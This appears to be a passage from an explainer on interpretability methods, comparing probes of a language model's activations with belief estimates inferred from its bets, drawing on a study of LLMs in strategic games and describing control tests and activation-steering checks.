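A probe can detect a fact in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that fact. Activations carry many details of a prompt, and some may not affect the later steps that produce a choice. A probe trained on correct answers can also do some of the inference itself by learning to combine details that the model never combines. For example, activations might record that a parcel has a red label and that red parcels go north, and a sufficiently flexible probe could work out the parcel's location from these two facts.

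In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested whether their probe was only reading a copy of the prompt from the model's activations. They trained the same simple type of predictor as the probe directly on the information in the prompt. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often an opponent took each action, a task close to counting. But it was near chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, so for these the activations must have contained more than a copy of the prompt.

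In four of their five tasks, probes recovered hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models reported them. The exception was the task with a secret word. The researchers could not train a standard probe for it, so they compared the activations with the model's own representations of the words. The probes may therefore have done better partly because they were trained on correct answers, since a probe can learn from those answers to correct a consistent distortion, while a model answering a question has no such training.

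### When behavioural and internal estimates disagree

Sobotka and colleagues calculated that acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. A model's choices can therefore imply a poor belief when its activations contain a much better one. To predict what the model will do next, the observer should rely on the estimate from choices, as long as that estimate has passed the earlier checks. The probe shows what information was available at a particular point in the network, which may help someone trying to improve the model.

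Suppose a model's bets imply a 50 per cent chance that parcel 17 is in the north depot, while a probe of its activations gives 95 per cent. To find out why they disagree, the observer can test the probe on information sets it was not trained on and compare it with a predictor that sees only the prompt. The observer should also repeat the earlier payoff check. If the model refuses the ticket even when the prompt states a probability of 95 per cent, the 50 per cent estimate is unreliable.

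If both estimates still hold, the observer can shift the activations towards "south" along the direction that the probe uses, and compare the effect with a random shift of the same size. If purchases fall after the first shift but not after the random one, that is evidence that the information affects the choice, though perhaps too weakly to produce the right bet. If purchases do not change, the observer can say that the information was present but that this edit gave no evidence that the model used it. Sobotka and colleagues found that such shifts changed models' actions only weakly.

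If the model's choices instead reliably follow a fact that the probe cannot find, the probe was probably applied to the wrong activations or was too simple to detect the fact. This is because information in the prompt can affect the model's answer only through its activations.
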